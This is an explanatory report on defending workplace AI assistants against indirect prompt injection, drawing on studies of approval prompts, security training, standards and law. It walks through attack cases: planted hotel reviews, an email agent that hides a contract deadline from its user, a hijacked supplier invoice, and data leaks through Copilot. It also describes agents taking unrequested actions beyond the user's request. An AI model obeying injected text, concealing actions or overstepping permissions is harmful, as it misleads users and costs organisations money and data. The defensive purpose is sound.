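*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) tests TACIT, which controls where an agent may send information. In one test, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the reviews word for word, including the recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The paper argues that it wasn't one, because its policy allows public reviews to reach the user. Both views are reasonable, since the agent used its tools correctly but delivered the attacker's message.

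In the purchasing case, the assistant could pay the right account, stay within the limit and still falsely tell the employee that the company had agreed to a price increase. The software could at least take the agreed price directly from the purchase order and display it beside the invoice total, so that the employee would see the difference even if the assistant's summary was wrong.

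## Can employees catch what the system misses?

An employee can stop an attack only if they notice something wrong while refusing can still help. In a zero-click attack, there is usually nothing to notice. A one-click attack involves a link, and an agent that needs permission must ask the employee for it, but the link and the request can both look ordinary. Studies suggest that people approve many requests they should refuse, and that training barely changes how often they click. There is stronger evidence that training gets people to report suspicious messages.

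### What would a careful employee see?

In a zero-click attack, the employee asks a normal question and gets what looks like a normal answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

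The purchasing employee checks the summary's figures, but this does not reveal the missing penalty clause. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar pattern among 36 people who oversaw AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not make the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found defects far more often on some tasks than on others. Employees' feeling that they checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that they did. A rule to "check outputs" might work better if it named the check, such as reading the price and penalty clauses in the original before anyone signs.

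In a one-click attack, the employee could refuse to click but often has no good reason to. SearchLeak's link, for example, led to a genuine Microsoft address. According to Varonis, a victim who clicked might have seen Copilot "thinking" and then an odd reply, but the data had already gone.

### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the largest set of figures on how people answer approval prompts. Users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone does not show that anyone was careless.

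Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition made people less careful, but most approved the command even early in a session.

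Anthropic also ran the same commands past a classifier it had built to replace the prompts. Its published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so they would have added very little as a second check.

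Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People might take more care with their own work, but the company's usage data show little evidence that they do. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

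Other researchers have found the same habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read approval prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which may overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a named script does not show what the script contains.

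Plainer wording in permission prompts helps, but not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Each prompt described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount.

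One group decided on every action. For another, a model let some routine actions through and passed the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". These are some of the approval rates when participants saw a prompt:

| Unrequested action | Decided on everything | Model screened first | Wrote own rules |
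|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a participant might have wanted a lounge pass. But the agent in this study was overstepping on its own, whereas an attacker could choose an action that looks like part of the task.

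The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Their few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without further attention. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison with the other two groups. All three groups reported feeling in control.

The most encouraging evidence for supervision comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). In the study, 22 people did web tasks that contained manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. They did half the tasks alone and half while watching a recording of Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI. In ten of the 16 tasks, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. They did so equally often in four tasks and less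 often in two. Supervisors nearly always checked when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

Supervisors did better mainly because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. They noticed fewer manipulations than people working alone, because they focused on what the agent had selected. When the page concealed relevant information, only a third avoided the trap. People can therefore be a useful check on an agent that visibly departs from its task, but they are poor at catching an attack that stays within the task.

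### When is an approval more than a formality?

In the case of the hijacked invoice, the assistant might request approval like this:

`The supplier has changed banks, as agreed. Pay the invoice?`

The model wrote that sentence after reading the criminal's email, so the explanation may be the criminal's own. Ordinary code could instead build the request from the payment order and the company's records:

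`Pay €1,250.00 to the account ending 7731. The account in our supplier record ends 2046.`

The employee now has a fact to act on, and the hidden text cannot remove it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same precaution for the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous, or tool results, where an injection would normally arrive. A human reviewer may need some of that material, but the software should at least keep it visibly separate from the facts of the request.

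Code that can detect the mismatch can also reject the payment, so employee approval is more useful for decisions a rule cannot make, such as whether to send a draft contract to a new contact at the supplier. In those cases, the approval prompt should show the recipient's full address, the file name, whether the recipient is outside the company, and whether the employee can undo the action.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reached similar conclusions after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. They recommend showing more clearly what an action will do and whether it can be undone. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may be tired. They also want users to have separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out an entire approach. If users can only refuse the one action, an agent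 that cannot email a file might try to share it through a link.

The number of approval prompts matters as much as their content. Software can allow reversible actions without asking and permanently block actions that nobody needs, so that employees see only a few prompts, each worth reading. It can also limit the damage from a careless click. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applied only within a specific boundary. In the version used for comparison, the same choice gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

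Another option is to ask for approval earlier, when the assistant presents its plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual actions, according to Anthropic. Many of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read them. Approving a plan can't replace the later check, because if the employee approves it before the assistant opens the supplier's email, the plan won't yet include the criminal's account number.

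Careful human review is still useful where mistakes would be serious. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The company warned that the classifier was not a substitute for careful human review of "high-stakes infrastructure". A finance employee who sees three payment requests a day, each with the relevant facts, is much better placed to catch a bad request than the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts.

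### What does awareness training change?

Most of the evidence on security training concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. Organisations test staff with simulated phishing emails. These tests do not cover prompt injection, but one-click attacks depend on much the same decision about whether to click.

KnowBe4, which sells security training, reports that about a third of employees fell for simulated phishing emails before training, and that training reduced that share by 86% (Security Today, *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%*, 2025). *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed one firm through a year of continuous training. The share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. New employees made up less than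 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks, which is a good reason to train people when they join.

A falling rate can be misleading, though, because some simulated emails are much more convincing than others. In a trial at a large American healthcare organisation, some fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others about 30%. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, who report the trial in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, accounted for this by randomly assigning more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, training people immediately after they clicked reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. Employees who had recently taken the organisation's annual course, which used KnowBe4's material, did no better than those who had taken it long before.

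One reason is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions that followed a click ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed interactive exercises were 19% less likely to click later, but Ho and colleagues note that these employees may have been more careful to begin with.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees of another company and found that a warning about possible consequences worked as well as the training material. They concluded that the benefit comes from the reminder, because people fall for phishing more from lack of attention than lack of knowledge. Forcing the most susceptible employees to complete the training didn't help. If attention is the main problem, a course on prompt injection is unlikely to make someone read the fiftieth approval prompt. Even an attentive employee wouldn't notice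 an unread email that the assistant retrieves in the background.

Training has a larger effect on reporting. Verizon's 2025 breach report, quoted by DomainTools, found that recently trained employees reported about 21% of simulated phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%, while their clicking fell by only about 5% in relative terms. This matters because an attacker may need only one person to click, but a security team may need only one person to report. If ten employees receive the same suspicious message and each decides independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

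at a 5% reporting rate: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

at a 21% reporting rate: 1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 91%

Signs worth reporting when using an AI assistant include an answer that draws on an unfamiliar email, a search nobody requested, or a saved memory the employee doesn't recognise. A report will rarely get stolen data back, but it may let the security team delete the email from other mailboxes before colleagues' assistants retrieve it. Reports help only if someone acts on them, and Cline left one unanswered for weeks.

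### What do staff still control?

The strongest argument for training and usage rules is based on what employees do before an attack. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents by setting limits in advance and planning the work with the agent, as well as by watching it and reviewing the results. Office staff make similar choices when they decide which accounts to connect, which files to hand over and whether to click "always allow".

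If the purchasing employee opens the supplier's document in a session that cannot search the company's files, the hidden paragraph can still distort the summary, but it can't make the AI retrieve the competitors' prices. The employee needs a product that offers such a session and a reason to use it, which a short training course could provide. Using such a session is easier to teach than spotting an attack, because the employee can do it every time without having to recognise anything.

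Usage rules also prevent harm that involves no attacker. According to Verizon's 2026 report, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, and 67% of users reach AI services on those devices through non-company accounts. They submitted source code more often than any other type of data. A rule about approved accounts also supports the technical defences, since an employer generally can't restrict tools or keep logs in an employee's personal account.

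Managers can blame the design for some incidents without excusing employees who ignore clear rules. Someone who pastes a customer list into a personal account, or turns off every approval prompt against instructions, has made a choice that the employer can fairly hold them to, unlike someone who asked an approved assistant a routine question. A reasonable test is whether a careful colleague with the same information and time would have acted differently.

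Responsibility for approvals is harder to judge. An employee bears some responsibility for approving a payment when the prompt shows two different account numbers, but less for clicking "Allow" on the fortieth near-identical prompt of the morning, because the designer could have predicted that click. Employers also have a practical reason to be careful with blame, since an employee who expects punishment for clicking a link has a reason not to report the odd reply that followed. Lain and colleagues found that a warning could make people more alert, but they cite earlier research in which attaching penalties to phishing tests did more harm than good.

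## What should an organisation put in place, and who is responsible for it?

Other people determine most of what an attack could do before an employee sees an approval prompt. A developer trains the model, a vendor may build the assistant around it, and the employer connects it to mail and files.

### Developer, vendor and customer

The European security standard for AI, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns duties by role. (ETSI is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.) A developer creates or adapts a model or system, a system operator deploys it, a data custodian controls access to the data, and the employees who use it are end-users. One organisation can have several roles. A company that buys an assistant is normally its operator and the custodian of the data it reads. A company that builds an assistant around someone else's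 model is also a developer, so it takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do:

| Task | Bought assistant | Built in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist injected instructions | Model developer | Model developer |
| Filter incoming text and check the output | Vendor | The company |
| Run the sandbox and choose which sites a page may load from | Vendor | The company |
| Decide who gets the assistant and which files they can open | Customer | The company |
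| Choose connectors and tools | Customer, from those the vendor offers | The company |
| Record what the assistant does | Vendor produces the logs; customer keeps and reads them | The company |
| Repair a flaw | Vendor | The company, with updates from its suppliers |

A connector is a link to another service, such as a mailbox or a file store. Settings differ between products and editions, so an administrator has to check which settings the company has. With Copilot, only Microsoft could repair the link filter or the sandbox.

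The work also needs an owner inside the company. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, argues that questions about AI security tend to go to machine learning teams, which can judge a model but often don't control access or logging. Security teams have long experience with both but may hear about an agent only after it is live. The article is an opinion piece without figures, but Cline's automated reader shows how a program for sorting messages can endanger a release process. Giving each assistant a named owner with the authority to delay its launch or switch it off would make such gaps easier to find.

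### What is connected to what?

An organisation should begin with a list of its assistants and their connections, because nobody can restrict a connection they don't know about. ETSI requires operators to keep an inventory that includes how their systems depend on each other. For prompt injection, the most useful extra column records whether outsiders can write to each source. An entry for the purchasing assistant might be:

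| Connection | Can outsiders write to it? | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's mailbox | Yes | Read and send email |
| Folder of supplier documents | Yes | Read |
| Contracts and price files | No | Read |
| Web search | Yes | Send search terms out and read pages |
| Memory | Indirectly, through anything the assistant reads | Read and add notes |

The table shows that web search can leak company data through the search terms, as well as expose the system to malicious instructions. It also shows that someone has to be able to inspect and clear the memory.

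The next control is file permissions, which limit the loss even if an attack gets past every other control, and which the customer can change without waiting for a vendor. Many companies have files that an employee once shared with everybody for convenience. An AI assistant's search can find in seconds a salary spreadsheet that a colleague might never come across. Administrators can start by restricting access to payroll, legal and acquisition files and to documents that contain passwords, then review access whenever someone changes jobs.

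A system built in-house can undo this work. If its search program uses one account that can open everything, an employee's question may bring back files that the employee could not open directly. The program has to check the employee's own permissions each time it retrieves something. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, gives the similar example of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. (ASD's ACSC is the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre.)

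### Fewer ways in and out

Each connector can let outside text in, let data out, or both. The number of possible routes through an assistant is roughly:

routes = ways in × ways out

Leaving memory aside, the purchasing assistant has three ways in (email, supplier documents and web pages) and two ways out (sending email and searching the web), which makes six routes. Switching off web search removes one way in and one way out, leaving two routes. Switching off outgoing email instead leaves three. Some routes are more dangerous than others, but a single feature can add several, so one that few people use may not be worth keeping.

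Permissions also tend to grow. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. They also recommend using credentials that expire when the job is done, and checking permission for each request instead of only at start-up.

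The same reasoning applies to features of the model. ETSI gives the example of a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If an assistant only has to process text, turning off its ability to read images removes one place where attackers can hide instructions.

Limits on outgoing traffic can stop some of the remaining attacks. A company that runs its own agent can put it on a network that blocks every destination except the few it needs, such as the model's service and the supplier database. If the company buys an assistant instead, the vendor's servers may make the requests, in which case the company's firewall can't block them. The company can still ask for limits on web access, external sharing and email to new recipients. Even with a strict list of allowed destinations, data can get out if a permitted service forwards it elsewhere, as Bing did in two of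 the Copilot attacks.

### What should the logs show?

A log of only the question and the answer would not explain most of the attacks on the purchasing employee. The useful part lies between them:

```
10:02:11  request    summarise the supplier's new terms
10:02:12  retrieved  new-terms.pdf (from an outside email)
10:02:14  tool call  search files: competitors' prices   ALLOWED
10:02:15  tool call  send email to an outside address    REFUSED
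```

The employee asked for a summary, but the assistant searched for prices right after reading an outsider's document. An investigator can see which document to examine and that the email was not sent. David C suggests that designers consider recording the model's full input and output, as well as its tool use. Approvals, new memories and the model version are also worth recording, since any of them may explain a change in behaviour.

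Logs contain confidential text and need protection too. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that agents should not have permission to write to logs, and that a person should review any request to delete one. The agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from the employee's. If a security team asks another AI system to summarise the logs, that system will also read the attacker's instructions, so it should have no tools it could use to carry them out.

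The refused email in the example should trigger an alert, because attackers often need several attempts. A single refusal may be an ordinary mistake by the model, but several after the assistant has opened the same document deserve a quick look. The agencies suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which is faster than waiting for an analyst.

Alerts on failed calls will miss an attack that works the first time, perhaps because the attacker practised on another copy of the product. Alerts should therefore also cover successful actions that are unusual for the task, such as a first message to a new address or a search of files unrelated to the request.

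### Testing before launch and after updates

ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it and recommends independent testers. To test for prompt injection, testers can fill a separate account with invented contracts and prices, then place instructions in the kinds of document the assistant will read in normal use. They should also include ordinary tasks to check that the assistant still does its job. Before a customer tests a product it has bought, it should check what the vendor's terms allow.

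A clean result means less than it may seem. Setting the chance that n independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives a rough upper limit for the success rate p:

p ≈ 3 / n

If 100 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail (0.97¹⁰⁰). Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 attacks, all of them failures. The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

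The result also applies only to the version tested. A vendor can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, and newer models are sometimes easier to fool. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, test it again and help operators evaluate the change, for example by giving them early access. The customer can keep its own tests and repeat them after each update, new connector or change of settings.

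### An incident plan

Someone has to be able to stop an attack without first finding out who is allowed to. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that on 3 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. That advice concerns intrusions driven by AI, but a company whose own assistant has followed a malicious email needs much the same preparation. A plan for the purchasing assistant could be:

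1. Switch off the connector or tool involved, or the whole assistant if nobody can tell which one it was.
2. Save the logs, the suspicious email and a copy of the assistant's memory.
3. Remove the email from every mailbox and from the search index.
4. Clear the memories the assistant has saved since the email arrived, and look for summaries or files it wrote from that email.
5. Replace any passwords or access keys within the assistant's reach, and confirm that the old ones no longer work.
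6. Repeat the attack in a test account before reconnecting anything.

Saving the evidence comes before cleaning up because deleting the email first could destroy the only record of how the attack worked. The fifth step would have helped Cline, which deleted the wrong token. ETSI requires operators to create and test an incident plan, and recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. For an assistant with memory, that means keeping dated copies of the memory. Without them, the company may have to clear all of it, including notes that employees rely on.

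NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out similar steps from preparation to reporting, and includes checking containment before an agent resumes work. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and it covers only actions that no operator or adversary directed. Its definition of an incident therefore excludes prompt injection, but its steps for saving evidence and shutting down an agent are still useful.

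Each of these measures has a limit that another may cover:

| Layer | Failure it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A connection that nobody is watching | Anything added since the last review |
| File permissions | Retrieval of files the employee never needed | Files the employee does need |
| Fewer connectors and tools | Attacks through features that nobody uses | Attacks through the remaining features |
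| Limits on outgoing traffic | Data sent to an unapproved address | Approved services that forward data; false summaries |
| Logs | Being unable to reconstruct an attack | Harm done before anyone reads them |
| Alerts | Repeated or unusual attempts | Attacks that succeed at once and look routine |
| Testing | Known attacks, and updates that weaken a defence | Attacks unlike those in the test |
| Incident plan | Attacks that continue, or return through memory | Data that has already left |

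### Why can layers fail together?

Suppose a company has two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

chance both miss = chance A misses × chance B misses an attack that A missed

The second figure is often much higher than 10%, because an attack that is hard for one filter to recognise tends to be hard for the other. In a made-up example with obvious and well-disguised attacks, the filters work independently within each group:

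| Attacks | Share of total | Each filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Well disguised | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Nearly seven times as many attacks get through as the simple multiplication predicts. An attacker who has practised on the product will send only well-disguised attacks, and two thirds of those get past both filters.

In Anthropic's coding study, 110 of the dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if the two checks had been independent.

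Filters built on similar models are likely to miss more of the same attacks, since the models may have learned from the same examples. Two filters can also fail together if both receive the supplier's document without its hidden text while the assistant receives the full version, because neither can detect an attack in text it never received. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend having redundant agents check each other's outputs, but two agents built on the same model may accept the same malicious sentence. The agencies also advise using several independent monitoring systems, which is safer if at least one applies plain rules in ordinary code.

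A rule that blocks unapproved addresses works regardless of an email's wording, so an attack that fools the model and both filters can still only send email to approved addresses. But even different kinds of control can fail together, for example because of one administrator's mistake or one vendor's faulty update. An organisation can test for this by running the same attacks against all the layers at once and counting how many get through.

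### What does official guidance ask for?

The four steps in David C's article for the NCSC are awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, and monitoring. The managers who own the risk also need to be aware that some of it will remain whatever product they buy. To make attacks harder, he accepts methods such as marking text from outside sources, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of products that promise to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

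David C linked these steps to ETSI TS 104 223, a technical specification from April 2025. ETSI has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"), so a company could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs.

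The standard also mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, but not in its numbered requirements, which give other examples of attacks, such as corrupted training data. Its general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks should cover injected instructions, but an organisation that works only from the listed examples could miss them. It should therefore add prompt injection to its own list of threats.

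For AI agents, the joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, CISA and other agencies recommends starting with low-risk tasks, increasing an agent's independence in stages, and reducing it again after failures. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

NIST, the US standards agency, has less finished material for agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt a widely used catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. NIST plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but by 20 October 2026 the project page had only an outline for predictive AI. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires US departments to write that in place of "artificial intelligence", so the documents cover ordinary assistants too.

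On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. It updates the series last published as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A shared vocabulary will help companies compare products and write contracts, but it doesn't list the settings they should use. Until the control overlays for agents appear, an organisation can get more practical help from ETSI and the joint guidance.

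### What does the law require?

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act concerns AI literacy. From February 2025, the 2024 text required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff understood those systems well enough. The European Commission later proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training. The European Parliament approved a package of simplifications in June 2026, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. Employers should therefore take the wording of Article 4 from the current consolidated Act, since many guides describe the original.

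Article 15 covers cybersecurity, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The 2024 text requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses, which fits prompt injection. An assistant that summarises supplier contracts would not usually be high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants generally would.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for most of the Act's listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time.

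A customer can also take on a provider's duties. Mills gives the example of a company that substantially modifies or repurposes a bought system for a high-risk use. An employer that turns a general assistant into a tool for rejecting applicants could therefore become responsible for meeting Article 15.

The duty to protect personal data already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, given current technology and cost, and regular testing of whether the measures work. It binds both the organisation that decides how to use the data and any company that processes it on the organisation's behalf, so buying an assistant doesn't transfer the whole duty to the vendor. The article does not mention prompt injection, but after EchoLeak and so much official guidance, an employer would find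 it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. If an attack exposes personal data, the employer may also have to notify the regulator at short notice, which is another reason to keep usable logs.

### Questions for a vendor

A customer cannot inspect most of a bought assistant, so it has to rely on the vendor's answers and on its contract. These questions cover the parts that only the vendor controls:

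- Can the customer keep outside email and documents out of retrieval, at least for some staff or tasks?
- Which outside addresses can the assistant's answers, code and saved files contact? Do any of those services fetch other addresses?
- Which protections are ordinary code and which depend on a model? Do several depend on the same model?
- Did the attackers in the vendor's tests adapt to the defences, and how many attempts did they get?
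- Do the logs include retrieved items, refused tool calls and changes to memory, and how long does the vendor keep them?
- Will the vendor announce a change of model in advance and let the customer test it?
- Which known weaknesses can the vendor not fix?
- When a researcher reports a flaw, when do customers hear about it?
- Can the customer switch off a single connector, or clear the memory of every user, without calling the vendor?
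- What help does the contract promise during an incident?

The ETSI standard supports several of these questions. It requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and recommends that they share test findings. It also requires a public policy for reporting flaws. A vendor may have good reasons to keep details such as a filter's exact rules from attackers, but it can describe how it tested the filter and what still gets through. The question about flaws matters because customers could not have restricted Copilot while EchoLeak was still open unless they knew about it.

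### When an LLM is the wrong tool

David C advises that an LLM may not suit a use that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. To decide whether this applies, the owner assumes that the model will follow an attacker's instructions once, with access to all its tools, and works out what the surrounding code would still allow.

The payment tool takes bank accounts from the company's records and caps each amount at the purchase order, so the worst result is overpaying a real supplier on a real order. The company could probably recover the money, and might accept that risk. If the assistant could also change the bank details in those records, one successful malicious email could redirect every later payment. No filter has a low enough failure rate to justify giving the assistant that access, and a form followed by a phone call to a known number would be enough for those changes.

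ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much of what companies buy assistants for, including comparing a supplier's offer with confidential prices. A company that uses agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks should record who accepted the risk and why. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If suppliers entered their invoices in a web form with fixed fields, ordinary software could check the amounts, and no model would have to read the email.
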